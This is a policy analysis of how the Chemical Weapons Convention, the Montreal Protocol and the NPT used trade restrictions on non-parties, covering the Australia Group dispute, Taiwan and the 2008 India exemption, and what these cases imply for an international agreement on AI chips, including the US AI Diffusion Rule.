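The ban could influence a government only if its companies traded enough Schedule 2 chemicals with members for the government to notice. The government also had to have no wish for chemical weapons and no quarrel with a neighbour that made staying out useful. A moderately industrialised state that signed in 1993 but was slow to ratify fits best. In such a state, a chemical company worried about the ban could get parliament to consider the treaty sooner.

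The pressure also depends on who has already joined. If a handful of states had imposed a ban early on, they would have lost customers and done outsiders little harm. By April 2000 the members included the United States, China, Japan and the large European producers, so an outsider had few other suppliers. An AI agreement would put more pressure on outsiders if the five main chip-supplying governments joined at the outset, and much less if any of them stayed out.

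Trade restrictions have not brought the four remaining holdouts into the Convention. Egypt and Israel both have chemical industries, so the ban does them some harm. But Egypt has long tied its accession to Israel's joining the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Israel weighs joining the Convention against the weapons its neighbours hold. Access to a few precursors matters little compared with those concerns. Both can also still buy Schedule 3 chemicals with a certificate, as well as mixtures with low concentrations of Schedule 2 precursors.

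North Korea, which other governments widely believe has a large chemical arsenal, did not respond when the OPCW tried to contact it in the year to August 2025. It has belonged since 1987 to the Biological Weapons Convention, which does not send inspectors into member countries. This suggests that North Korea cares more about avoiding inspections than about the trade it loses by staying out of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

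South Sudan, by contrast, has almost no chemical industry for the ban to hurt and no obvious reason to refuse to join. The OPCW announced in December 2017 that South Sudan was going to join, according to a notice listed by Surf Wiki. Two of the country's representatives attended the 2024 conference as observers.

Gaps in parties' national laws further weaken the pressure on non-parties to join. The OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2024) counted 29 parties with no implementing legislation.

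### Taiwan, which could not join

On the available record, Taiwan's government took the ban more seriously than any other government outside the convention. It could not respond by joining because its statehood was disputed.

Its companies had reason to worry. Chou and Liu warned in 2000 that the ban would cut supplies to makers of plastics, medicines, cosmetics, textiles, dyes and farm chemicals. Making the chemicals in Taiwan would not pay, because the local market was small and the technology was lacking, so some companies might have to move overseas. The economics ministry drew up a list of responses, which Chou and Liu, in *Taiwan Considers Action to Lessen Impact on Industry of Chemical Weapons Convention*, set out:

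- seek foreign support to join the treaty, or to be treated as a member
- allow indirect imports of all the listed chemicals from mainland China
- switch to blends and weaker concentrations
- buy from other non-parties
- help companies develop substitutes

The first item is what supporters of the trade rule would hope to see. FAS's *Chemical Weapons* says that Taiwan's defence ministry had already stated in December 1998 that it would follow the convention's rules, but it also notes persistent reports of a Taiwanese weapons programme. Taiwan later asked Japan to support its participation, but Japan refused because it suspected Taiwan of developing chemical weapons, according to a leaked 2006 cable from the American Institute in Taiwan, the de facto US embassy.

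Officials also prepared for a ban on transfers of Schedule 3 chemicals, which was never imposed. Chou and Liu reported in *CWC to Ban Transfers of Schedule 3 Chemicals to Non-Parties* that officials expected the OPCW to consider the ban from April 2002, and that it would have affected circuit boards, silicon wafers and displays. Officials planned to help companies make the chemicals domestically or find substitutes.

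The main source on what happened with Schedule 2 chemicals is a second leaked cable, the American Institute in Taiwan's *CWC-Restricted Chemicals in Taiwan* (2007). By then mainland China was Taiwan's only acknowledged foreign supplier. China called the shipments "internal transfers" within one country and therefore considered them outside the ban. According to Taiwanese customs records, about $5 million worth of five Schedule 2 chemicals arrived from China between January 2004 and October 2006, or less than $2 million a year. Taiwan also had stockpiles, mostly from before 2000, and one company made a small quantity for its own use. The American diplomats saw no acute shortage.

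The sums involved were tiny, but Taiwanese companies needed the chemicals to clean and treat semiconductors, specialty glass and electronic parts, and the island then did about two-thirds of the world's contract chipmaking. The diplomats worried that China could cut off the supply or use it to draw the industry to the mainland.

China also gained in Schedule 3 trade, supplying about half of Taiwan's imports. Other members required a certificate from Taiwan's trade bureau, but China accepted one from a private industry association. This was easier to get, so Chinese companies won business. The diplomats pointed out that these certificates gave little assurance about where the chemicals went.

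The proposed remedy was for Australia, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States to inspect Taiwan's chemical plants and replace China as the supplier. Taiwanese officials reacted well to the idea, including inspections of military sites, but said it would need approval at the highest level. It isn't clear how those five countries could have supplied Schedule 2 chemicals without breaking the ban themselves.

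This account rests heavily on one government's reporting at one moment, and that government had an interest in reducing Taiwan's reliance on China. If the cable was accurate, the ban made Taiwan willing to accept inspections, then left it dependent on China, the one member that interpreted the rule loosely. A chip agreement could go wrong in the same way if one supplier found a legal argument for continuing to sell.

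### Evidence that would settle the question

Accession dates are public, but the trade data needed to test the rule's effect are missing. For each of the 110 states outside the treaty in April 1997, a researcher would need to know how much Schedule 2 material it bought from members and sold to them before the ban. If the rule worked, the states with the most trade to lose should have joined sooner than similar states with little to lose, and the difference should be widest in the months before 29 April 2000. The dates on which the same states joined the Biological Weapons Convention would provide a check, because a government that was simply quick to join treaties would have joined both quickly.

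Customs statistics are a poor source for judging whether trade restrictions led states to join, because the codes of the time often grouped the listed chemicals with harmless ones. The OPCW holds better data in its members' declarations of exports to each country from 1997 onwards. End-use certificates from the three interim years would show which foreign companies stood to lose their supply, and researchers could then check whether those companies' governments ratified.

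The ratification debates and cabinet papers of the 45 governments that joined between April 1997 and April 2000 are the most useful records of what ministers were thinking, which numbers would not show.

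## The Australia Group and the complaint of discrimination among members

A country that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention escapes the treaty's ban on trade with non-parties, but its companies may still fail to get the chemicals they order. Many exporting governments require a licence for such sales even when the buyer's country is a party, and they can refuse to grant one. Some began licensing before the treaty existed, coordinated their rules through the Australia Group, and kept licensing after they joined the treaty. Iran and other parties argue that this licensing breaks a promise in the treaty.

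### How the group began and who belongs to it

In early 1984 a United Nations team found that Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran and had bought at least some of the ingredients through legitimate trade. Several countries then put export controls on such chemicals. According to the Australia Group's *History*, the controls differed from country to country and buyers soon tried to get around them, so Australia proposed a meeting to align them. Fifteen countries and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985.

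The group now has 42 member countries, including all 27 in the European Union, plus the EU itself. Only Mexico and India have joined since 2007 (Brockmann 2025, *The Australia Group at 40*). Russia, China and Iran are not members.

An applicant to the Australia Group must be a party in good standing to the chemical and biological weapons treaties, have effective export controls, and make, export or tranship the goods on the group's lists. A country that only imports them does not qualify, although the controls affect it. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an applicant. Non-members can declare that they follow the group's guidelines, as Kazakhstan did in 2015 and Albania and Montenegro did in 2025, but this gives them no vote and no automatic path to membership.

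### What members control and how they refuse

All members license exports of 89 chemical weapons precursors, according to the Australia Group's *Activities*. Some of these, such as hydrogen fluoride and sodium cyanide, are not in any of the treaty's schedules. Members also license exports of biological agents, chemical manufacturing equipment and the related technology. A party can therefore be entitled under the treaty to buy a precursor and still need a foreign government's permission to buy a corrosion-resistant reactor to process it in.

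The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) are not legally binding, and each government applies them through its own law. Under the guidelines, a government should refuse a sale if it judges that the buyer intends the goods for a weapons programme or for terrorism, or that there is "a significant risk of diversion". The guidelines list eight factors to consider, including the buyer's record, the role of any middlemen, the recipient state's export controls and whether treaties such as the Chemical Weapons Convention apply. A state's membership of the convention counts in the buyer's favour, but it does not decide whether the sale can go ahead, as it does under the convention's own trade rule.

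Members also have a "no undercut" policy, which the Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance* dates to June 2002. Suppose a company orders phosphorus trichloride from Germany and the German government refuses the licence. If the company then places the same order in Japan, the Japanese government must consult Germany before approving the sale, but the decision is still Japan's. The duty to consult ends if the German refusal expires or Germany withdraws it. One refusal probably makes others more likely, since a government that approves the sale has to explain to an ally why it disagrees.

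The guidelines also include a "catch-all" rule for unlisted goods. If a government tells an exporter that such goods may be meant for chemical or biological weapons, the exporter needs a licence for them. The no-undercut policy does not cover refusals under this rule.

### The promise in Article XI

Under Article XI of the convention, on economic and technological development, parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of chemicals, equipment and technical information for permitted purposes, according to the text on the US Department of State's *Article XI* page. Paragraph 2(c) requires them not to maintain restrictions among themselves, expressly including those in other international agreements, that are "incompatible with the obligations undertaken under this Convention" and would impede peaceful trade in chemistry.

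The dispute depends on the meaning of "incompatible", which the article does not define. The critics can argue that the treaty already uses declarations and inspections to tell peaceful users from others, and that requiring extra permission for trade between parties conflicts with the duty to facilitate exchange. The group's members can argue that a refusal meant to stop a weapons programme serves the treaty's main obligation and so cannot be incompatible with it.

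The group defends its controls by citing the convention, so critics can also invoke paragraph 2(d), which bars parties from using the convention as grounds for measures other than those "provided for, or permitted" in it. The group's best answer is that Article VI requires each party to ensure that nobody transfers toxic chemicals or precursors for prohibited purposes, and requiring a licence is an obvious way to do that.

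The group's members gave critics some reason to expect looser controls. In August 1992, as negotiators were finishing the treaty, Australia told the Conference on Disarmament on the members' behalf that they would review their controls with the aim of removing them for parties in full compliance. Paragraph 2(e) of Article XI also requires every party to review its rules on chemical trade. Australia's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Implementation* (1999) cites that duty in reporting changes to the country's licensing. But licensing remained, and the 1992 statement did not specify who would judge whether a party was in full compliance, so in practice each exporting government judges for itself.

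### The complaint of Iran and the non-aligned parties

Brockmann records that non-aligned states were already arguing during the Convention's negotiations that Article XI would make barriers to the chemical trade inadmissible. They argue that a party that gives up chemical weapons, opens its industry to inspectors and declares its trade should be able to buy what other parties buy. They object that the Australia Group, which such a party had no part in forming, decides what it may buy.

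Iran presses the complaint of discrimination hardest. Its *Statement on Article XI* (2023), made at that year's review conference, credits the article with "a pivotal role in marshalling universal support" for the convention and accuses certain parties of "persistent non-compliance" with it. If the first claim is right, the prospect of access helped bring states into the convention, but Iran has an interest in saying so and offers no evidence. Later that year, Iran (2023) warned the OPCW that leaving obstacles to development in place would "irreparably impair the integrity of the Convention".

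Najafi (2022), Iran's deputy foreign minister, came closest to naming the Australia Group, calling "arbitrary export control exclusive clubs" inconsistent with the convention's objectives. Najafi also recalled Iranians who still suffer from the chemical attacks of the 1980s. The group was formed in response to those attacks. In June 2026, its members listed Iran, Russia and North Korea among the countries whose proliferation activities concerned them.

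The wider group of critics, the Non-Aligned Movement and China, uses similar language. Their *Statement on Behalf of the Members of the Non-Aligned Movement* (2026), which Uganda's ambassador delivered to the OPCW's Executive Council in March, calls for the removal of "any discriminatory restrictions" against parties, which it describes as contrary to the letter and spirit of the convention and harmful to trust. It also urges the remaining non-parties to join and insists that they "should not derive any benefit" from staying out. These governments therefore object to discrimination among members but accept it against outsiders.

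Part of the complaint is about sanctions, which would remain even if the Australia Group's members abolished their chemical licensing. The statement's paragraphs on Article XI mention unilateral coercive measures and the fuel blockade of Cuba, but not the Australia Group. Najafi's speech dwelt on sanctions that affect medical supplies.

The charge of unequal treatment has a basis in the group's own guidelines. They let each government speed up licences for destinations it judges to have "consistently excellent" non-proliferation credentials, and they make special provision for trade within the European Union. Two parties with identical treaty obligations and equally clean inspection records can therefore wait different lengths of time for the same chemical, and one may not get it.

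### The group's reply

The Australia Group's *Relationship with the CWC and the BWC* bases the group's legal defence on Article I, which forbids parties to help anyone, in any way, to make chemical weapons. A government that approved a sale believing the buyer would make nerve agent would break that article, whatever Article XI says about trade. This argument is strong when the exporting government has good evidence, but weaker when it has only a suspicion. The phrase "a significant risk of diversion" can cover both cases.

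Recent cases support the suppliers' view that treaty membership is not enough. Syria has been a party since 2013, but in May 2026 the OPCW's Director-General announced a significant discovery of undeclared munitions and chemicals from the former regime's programme (Australia Group, 2026). The Australia Group also raised the alleged use of chloropicrin against Ukraine and asked all countries to control its export strictly. Chloropicrin is a Schedule 3 chemical and Russia is a party, so the treaty's trade rule does not even require an end-use certificate for a shipment to Russia. An exporting country that wants to stop such a shipment has to rely on its national controls.

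The group also argues that its controls do little harm. Members judge each application separately, and the Australia Group describes the effect on total trade as "minimal", saying that licensing affects sales to only a small number of countries. French (2026), in *Statement by Dr Gregory French, Permanent Representative of Australia to the OPCW*, told the Executive Council that the lists and guidelines "strike the appropriate balance" between stopping proliferation and enabling trade.

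The group gives no count of applications or refusals to support these claims. Members tell one another about refusals, but Brockmann describes this exchange as strictly confidential. So neither an outsider nor a country that believes it receives more than its share of refusals can check whether they are rare.

A low overall refusal rate would not settle Iran's complaint, because the refusals could still be concentrated on a few countries. If members decided 10,000 applications in a year and refused 100, the overall rate would be 1 per cent. If 80 of those refusals were among 200 applications for one country, that country's rate would be 40 per cent. The group says that its controls affect only a few countries, which suggests that refusals are concentrated in this way. Counts of refusals would also leave out orders that exporters turned down without applying because they expected a refusal.

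A fair test would need figures on applications, refusals and waiting times for each destination, separated by whether the country is a party. The group could publish these figures in aggregate without naming companies or revealing intelligence. If the figures showed that members refuse few sales even to the countries they watch most closely, the reply to the complaint would be much stronger.

### How the parties have handled the dispute

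The convention's parties hold a review conference about every five years. The first, in 2003, repeated Article XI's undertaking not to maintain incompatible restrictions in nearly the same words. Both sides could accept this wording because it did not settle what "incompatible" meant.

The second conference, in 2008, agreed a final declaration only after the talks ran into Saturday morning. About 20 states negotiated it in a side room while the other delegations waited for news, according to CBW Events' *The Final Day (and a half)* (2008). The third, in 2013, also agreed a final document. The conferences of 2018 and 2023 did not, according to the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF, 2023).

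Export controls do not seem to have caused the latest review conference to fail. *CWC Review Conference Fails to Achieve Consensus* (Rozei, 2023) reported that Russia and Syria blocked the text because it mentioned Syria's use of chemical weapons. *Report by the Chairperson of the Committee of the Whole* (Zabalgoitia Trejo, 2023), by the chair of the drafting committee, described a "fundamental divergence of views" without listing the subjects of disagreement. The failure still left the parties with no new common position on Article XI.

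The argument has moved slowly between these conferences. The non-aligned parties and China proposed a plan of action on Article XI in November 2007. In December 2011 the parties adopted a decision on how to implement the article, and the OPCW now holds a yearly workshop to review progress. In March 2026 the non-aligned parties and China were still calling for the 2007 plan and asked the OPCW's staff to report on gaps in carrying out the 2011 decision.

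China has also taken the issue to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted China's resolutions on the "peaceful uses" of technology in 2021, 2022 and 2024. Many governments read them as criticism of the supplier groups. According to Brockmann, every Australia Group country voted against them or abstained. But Kazakhstan, then the only country formally following the group's guidelines from outside, voted for all three, which suggests that a government can adopt the group's controls and still resent how others use them. India, which belongs to both the Australia Group and the Non-Aligned Movement, abstained each time.

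In 2004 Security Council Resolution 1540 obliged every state to maintain effective export controls, which made it harder for critics to argue that such controls are illegitimate in themselves. Most countries that have introduced controls since then use some version of the group's lists. The lists are therefore a near-global standard, although most of the governments that apply them had no say in writing them.

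### Guaranteed access or the power to refuse

The OPCW describes upholding the ban while promoting trade as "a very delicate balancing-act". The difficulty is clearest when a country wants to buy undiluted Schedule 2 chemicals from a supplier in the Australia Group.

| Buyer's country | The treaty's rule | The supplier government's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Party that the supplier trusts | Sale allowed | Approves, perhaps by a faster procedure |
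| Party that the supplier distrusts | Sale allowed | Judges each order and may refuse |
| Non-party | Sale banned | Must refuse |

Joining moves a country out of the bottom row, but the supplier decides which of the other two rows it enters. Suppose a non-party wants to buy $10 million of these chemicals a year. If it expects suppliers to approve 90% of its orders by value once it joins, membership is worth $9 million a year in trade. If it expects them to approve 20%, membership is worth $2 million, though it must accept the same inspections. The countries that expect many refusals are the ones that suppliers suspect of wanting weapons, so the incentive to join is weakest for the governments whose membership would reduce the danger most.

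A treaty could instead guarantee supply to every party until the treaty's inspectors found a violation. This would make joining worth more, but suppliers could no longer refuse a sale because of their own doubts. The undeclared Syrian munitions became known about thirteen years after Syria joined. Under such a guarantee, exporters might have had to keep selling precursors to the Assad government for much of that time.

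As a compromise, a treaty could presume that parties will get what they order, limit refusals to stated grounds, and require the refusing government to explain itself to the treaty's staff within a fixed time. The Australia Group already publishes the factors its members consider, and its refusals can expire. But its guidelines give the refused buyer no right to reasons and no right to appeal to anyone outside the group. Suppliers would probably resist granting either right, because the reasons often come from intelligence they will not share and stating them would amount to accusing another party of cheating.

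An AI agreement would face the same choice over chips, and the choice would be harder if access to chips were the main reason to join. Renting out compute would worry suppliers less than selling chips, but a customer that could lose access at any time might see little reason to accept inspections in return.

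## Trade with outsiders under the ozone and nuclear treaties

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that phases out ozone-depleting chemicals, restricts trade with non-parties more widely than the Chemical Weapons Convention does. The evidence that its restrictions led states to join is also stronger. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) began with a much weaker trade rule. Supplier governments tightened it decades later, then exempted India, the largest country outside the treaty.

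### What Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol bans

The protocol entered into force in January 1989. It first covered the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam and to clean circuit boards, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. The current text, in *Article 4* from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), required parties to stop importing these substances from non-parties on 1 January 1990 and to stop exporting them to non-parties on 1 January 1993.

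The export ban originally bound only developing-country parties, under the 1987 wording published as UNEP's *Article 4*. Industrial countries, which made most of the CFCs, faced a milder penalty. The protocol caps each party's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, and from 1993 parties could no longer subtract exports to non-parties. A country that made 100 tonnes and sold 20 to a non-party had to count all 100 against its cap. Later amendments extended the export ban to every party, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997).

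Article 4 also covers products containing the substances. The parties listed six categories, including car air conditioners, refrigerators and most aerosols. The list took effect in May 1992. Parties that had not objected to it had a year from that date to ban imports of those products from non-parties.

The negotiators also considered restricting products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents. In 1993 an expert panel concluded that tests would often find no trace of CFCs and that checking would cost far more than it was worth, so the parties dropped the idea. An AI agreement would have the same difficulty if it tried to restrict services built on models that a non-party had trained with its own chips, because a customer using a finished model has no reliable way to tell what hardware trained it.

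When the parties to the Montreal Protocol add substances by amendment, a state that has not accepted the new controls counts as a non-party for those substances. By 1997 the protocol had 163 parties, but only 72 had ratified its 1992 Copenhagen Amendment. South Korea broke the ban on trade with non-parties by exporting 37 tonnes of HCFCs, a CFC substitute, in 2008 and 18.2 tonnes in 2009 to a state outside that amendment. The parties recorded the breach in a decision published by UNEP but took no further action because South Korea had promised to stop. An AI agreement would need frequent updates as chips improve, so its members could also end up bound by different sets of controls.

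### The exemption for compliant non-parties

Under Article 4, paragraph 8 of the Montreal Protocol, parties may trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties determines that the non-party fully complies with the protocol's controls, and if the non-party has submitted data to show this. The 1987 version exempted only imports from such a state, while the current one also exempts exports to it. *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor, 1996) describes how a small committee of government representatives reviewed the data to help decide which non-parties qualified.

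The exemption in paragraph 8 makes the rule much easier to defend against charges of discrimination, because a state that complies can keep trading without signing. States have less reason to join as a result, but they still have a reason to comply, which matters more for the ozone layer. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no equivalent exemption. One might have helped Taiwan, which was willing to consider inspections but could not join. However, paragraph 8 applies to a "State", so Taiwan's disputed status could have been a problem under a similar exemption too.

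The ozone treaty's exemption for non-parties that follow its rules would be harder to apply to AI. The ozone parties could judge compliance largely from annual figures on production and trade. A non-party claiming to follow an AI agreement's safety rules would probably have to admit inspectors to its data centres, which would mean accepting most of the burden of membership without getting a vote.

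### Which states the ozone rule moved

South Korea is the most cited case. Its output of the controlled substances rose from 36 per cent of its consumption in 1989 to 52 per cent in 1990, and according to the OECD study it could probably have become self-sufficient. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the protocol's rules on products threatened its access to the American and European markets. It joined the protocol on 27 February 1992.

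Jha and Hoffmann, in *Achieving Objectives of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, a collection of country studies, are more cautious. They agree that the trade measures influenced South Korea's decision to join, but take the late date as a sign that the measures mattered less than people sometimes claim. The date could also suggest the opposite, because the 1990 ban on trade in the chemicals did little harm to a country that could make its own. The ban on products was the serious threat, and South Korea joined about fifteen months before the deadline for imposing it.

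Money probably doesn't explain South Korea's decision to join. Developing countries that joined got ten extra years to phase out the substances and help from a Multilateral Fund paid for by richer members, but only if they used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year. South Korea used 0.62 kilograms in 1992. Jha and Hoffmann report that it therefore joined without the extra time and had to pay into the fund, though the OECD says it lost these concessions after joining. South Korea got the extra time in 1994 but agreed not to draw on the fund.

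Fear of a ban on products made with CFCs may have been enough to persuade South Korea to join the ozone treaty. Much of its electronics industry used CFCs only as solvents, so this ban would have hurt it more than the treaty's other trade restrictions. The parties abandoned the ban the year after South Korea joined.

Thailand made no CFCs and would have lost its main suppliers by staying out of the Montreal Protocol. According to the Thai case study in Jha and Hoffmann's collection, trade played a key role in the country's decision to join in 1989. India made its own CFCs and sold them mostly at home, so the expectation of money and technology mattered more than trade in its decision to join in 1992. Members had agreed to add $80 million to the protocol's fund, on top of an initial $160 million, to cover India and China.

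Very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before members agreed to create the fund in 1990, which makes it hard to separate the fund's effect from that of the trade rules. According to the OECD, the fund brought in India and China, and the trade rules then made staying out a bad choice for almost everyone else. That seems plausible, and it fits the three countries' different reasons for joining.

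Wagner (2016) tried to measure the effect, using ratification dates to estimate whether one state's decision to join the protocol hastened or delayed others'. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, cite an earlier version of that work as showing that early members caused others to join because of the trade restriction. That result depends on a model of how governments decide, though, and the fund was starting up in the same years. Nobody seems to have done a similar study of the chemical treaty.

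### Why outsiders believed the threat

A government that bans trade with another country usually hurts its own companies, so the target may doubt the threat. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that the ozone treaty's threat to ban trade with non-parties was credible because members gained by carrying it out. If members had cut CFC production but kept trading freely, production could have moved to non-parties, which could have exported CFCs back to members. Economists call this leakage. The ban prevented it, so members had a reason to impose the ban even if it persuaded no other country to join.

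Barrett adds that threats usually become less credible as they become more severe, and that using blunt trade restrictions to enforce an unfair agreement could start a trade war. He also writes that members never had to impose the ozone restrictions because the threat was enough. This slightly overstates the case, because the bans were legally in force and South Korea got into trouble for breaking one, but soon few outsiders were left for the bans to hurt.

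A ban on selling chips to non-parties would be credible for the same reason if members limited their own AI development and expected the restricted work to move abroad. Without serious limits, little work would move abroad, and the ban would look more like commercial pressure. Suppliers may still have a security reason to refuse sales, but that reason would still apply after the buyer signed the treaty.

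### The tipping point

An outsider loses more trade as more states join, so staying out can stop being worthwhile once membership passes a certain number. Suppose joining costs a state 9 units, and staying out loses it trade worth 2 units with each member. The state would stay out if there were four members, because it would lose only 8 units, but would join if there were five, because staying out would then lose it 10.

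If a supplier outside the agreement replaces half of the lost trade, the state loses only 1 unit per member. The loss equals the cost of joining when there are nine members, so the state is better off inside only when there are ten or more.

| Members | Loss from staying out | Loss if an outside supplier replaces half |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 9 | 18 | 9 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 |

Once one state joins, others can follow. Without the outside supplier, a second state whose cost of joining is 11 units would stay out while there were five members. When the first state becomes the sixth member, the second state's loss from staying out rises to 12, so it joins too. With seven members, the loss is 14, so a third state whose cost is 13 also joins. If the agreement had started with four members, none of the three would have joined.

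Members can start the process by paying part of the first state's costs. If they pay it 2 units, joining costs it only 7, and four members are enough. According to the OECD, the Multilateral Fund worked in roughly this way.

Countries can also get stuck below a tipping point. Barrett and Dannenberg model countries that put tariffs on outsiders to support a shared goal such as limiting climate change. They find that if outsiders can retaliate, cooperation is harder to reach, and staying out can be the safer choice for a government unsure of what others will do, even when all would gain by joining. In a laboratory experiment, they had players vote on whether to link trade to the shared goal. When one vote could impose the link on everyone, groups tried linking more often but also failed more often to get everyone to cooperate. Groups did better overall when the link took effect only with a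 majority large enough to pass the tipping point.

For chips, retaliation is a real possibility. China refines most of the world's rare earths, for example, and could withhold them from members.

### Why the share of chip supply matters more than the number of members

The example treats every member as an equally valuable trading partner, which is wrong for chips. Suppose access to AI chips is worth 20 units to a state, and it would still lose 9 by joining. If the members control 40 per cent of the supply and other sellers cannot expand, the state loses 8 by staying out, so it does not join. If they control 50 per cent, it would lose 10 by staying out, so it joins. A single member with half the supply therefore has the same effect as five members in the first example. A hundred members that make no chips or chipmaking equipment would add almost nothing to the loss.

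Members that only buy chips can still help by stopping companies from reselling them to outsiders. They could also put pressure on outsiders by refusing imports from them, as the ozone parties did, which would make the number of members more important.

The ozone negotiators also made the protocol's entry into force depend on ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals. The first 46 parties included all the major producers, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. An AI agreement could set a similar condition, taking effect only when its members controlled, say, 90 per cent of advanced chip production.

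Members' current share of supply can exaggerate what a state loses by staying outside the agreement. If an outside supplier can double its output within two years, a state may wait rather than join. CFCs also had no future, because members were giving them up and companies were already developing substitutes. AI chips keep gaining value, so an outsider has more to lose but also more reason to build its own industry.

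### The nuclear treaty's original trade rule

The NPT, in force since 1970, allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and bars all other parties from having them. Article III requires those other parties to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts material to weapons.

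Article III also forbids parties to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to any state without recognised nuclear-weapon status unless the material involved is under safeguards. Parties can therefore legally sell to non-parties on that condition. As first applied, the rule gave non-parties easier terms than members. A non-party could import a reactor, admit inspectors to it, and run another reactor without inspections, whereas a member without nuclear weapons had to accept inspections at both.

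In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, which showed the risk of relying on assurances of peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which publishes export guidelines that, like the Australia Group's, are not legally binding. In 1992 its members agreed not to make new sales of reactors or fuel to any state outside the five recognized nuclear-weapon states unless all of that state's nuclear facilities were under safeguards. The NPT's parties endorsed that condition in 1995.

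As with the ozone exemption, a non-party could in principle meet the condition without signing the treaty, in this case by accepting inspections. But for India, Pakistan and Israel, inspections at all their nuclear sites would have meant giving up their weapons programmes, and none of them agreed. Argentina and Brazil accepted full safeguards in the early 1990s and later joined the NPT. The suppliers' pressure may have helped, but both countries had also recently returned to civilian rule and were ending their nuclear rivalry.

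### The 2008 exemption for India

In 2005 the United States and India announced a plan to resume civilian nuclear trade. India would separate its civilian facilities from its military ones and put 14 of its 22 power reactors, built or under construction, under safeguards. On 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which then had 45 members and decided by consensus, exempted India from the requirement for inspections at all of its nuclear facilities. India repeated its voluntary promise not to test weapons and agreed to tighten its export controls. It did not join the NPT or give up its weapons.

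India needed the trade because a uranium shortage had its reactors running at about half capacity in 2008. With imported fuel, they reached nearly 80 per cent within four years.

Supporters of the exemption argued that more than three decades of restrictions had not changed India's position, and that some inspections were better than almost none. They also argued that India had a good record of not spreading nuclear technology, and that more nuclear power could reduce its use of coal. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, backed the deal.

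Opponents answered that the deal would add fewer inspections than it seemed, because six of the 14 reactors were already subject to safeguards as a condition of their import. Foreign fuel for the civilian reactors would also leave more of India's own uranium for weapons. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out for tougher conditions, including an automatic end to trade if India conducted another nuclear test, but the final text provided only for members to consult.

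The exemption also named one country instead of setting conditions that others could meet. Pakistan and Israel wanted similar treatment. China has since built more reactors in Pakistan, arguing that agreements made before it joined the suppliers' group in 2004 cover them.

The exemption removed most of India's trade incentive to join the NPT and gave other outsiders a reason to wait. In the earlier example, a state facing five members would lose 10 by staying out and 9 by joining, so it joins. If it sees a 20 per cent chance that members will exempt it anyway, its expected loss from staying out falls to 8, so it stays out. The exemption probably did little practical damage to NPT membership, since almost every state had already joined and no party has left because of the deal. An AI agreement would be more vulnerable to exemptions, because most states would still be deciding whether to join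 when it began, and the outsiders best placed to win exemptions would be the large markets whose membership mattered most.

The exemption was also unfair to states such as Brazil, which had kept their side of the bargain by giving up nuclear weapons and accepting inspections of all their nuclear facilities. India got access to the same trade while keeping its weapons and its uninspected military reactors.

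### The complaint of permanent inequality

The NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. India can therefore join only by disarming, and changing the rule would need the consent of all five. In 1998, Jaswant Singh, who became India's foreign minister that year, called this arrangement "nuclear apartheid".

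Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty commits every party to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline, and more than fifty years later the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty still have their weapons. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, but in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely, so the states without nuclear weapons can no longer make a further extension depend on disarmament.

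Defenders reply that the treaty also benefits states without nuclear weapons, because it helps to stop their neighbours from acquiring them, and that a treaty opened for signature in 1968 could not have eliminated existing arsenals. A government might accept the bargain for these reasons, but it would still be unequal.

The ozone treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention avoid most of this complaint. Developing countries had longer to give up CFCs but had to reach the same end point, and every party to the Chemical Weapons Convention must destroy its chemical weapons. An agreement on AI chips could follow either pattern. If chip-producing states kept the right to train models that other members could not, the complaint about the nuclear treaty would apply in full, even if every country were free to join.

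## The US AI Diffusion Rule and its ranking of countries

In January 2025 the United States issued a regulation, without negotiating a treaty, that sorted every country into one of three groups and set different limits on AI chips for each. BIS announced the regulation, called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion or AI Diffusion Rule, a week before President Biden left office. The Trump administration dropped it two days before companies had to comply, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. But it was probably the closest any government has come to a worldwide rule on who may buy AI chips, and a members-only agreement would have to answer many of the same objections.

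### The controls of 2022 and 2023

On 7 October 2022 BIS began requiring licences for sales of the most powerful AI chips, and of equipment for making advanced chips, to buyers in China, with a general presumption that it would refuse them. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers slightly weaker chips that fell outside the rule. BIS found that these had "nearly comparable AI model training capability" (Allen and Goldston, 2025, *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*). In October 2023 BIS extended the controls to many more chips and machines. It also required licences for sales to countries in the Middle East and Central Asia, partly because officials worried that Chinese organisations were renting chips abroad or buying them through shell companies.

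The new licences led to long negotiations. The Emirati technology company G42 got Nvidia chips only after it agreed to sell its stakes in Chinese firms, remove its Huawei equipment and work with Microsoft. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) explains that officials thought such negotiations were too slow to repeat for every country. The Diffusion Rule was their attempt to set standard terms.

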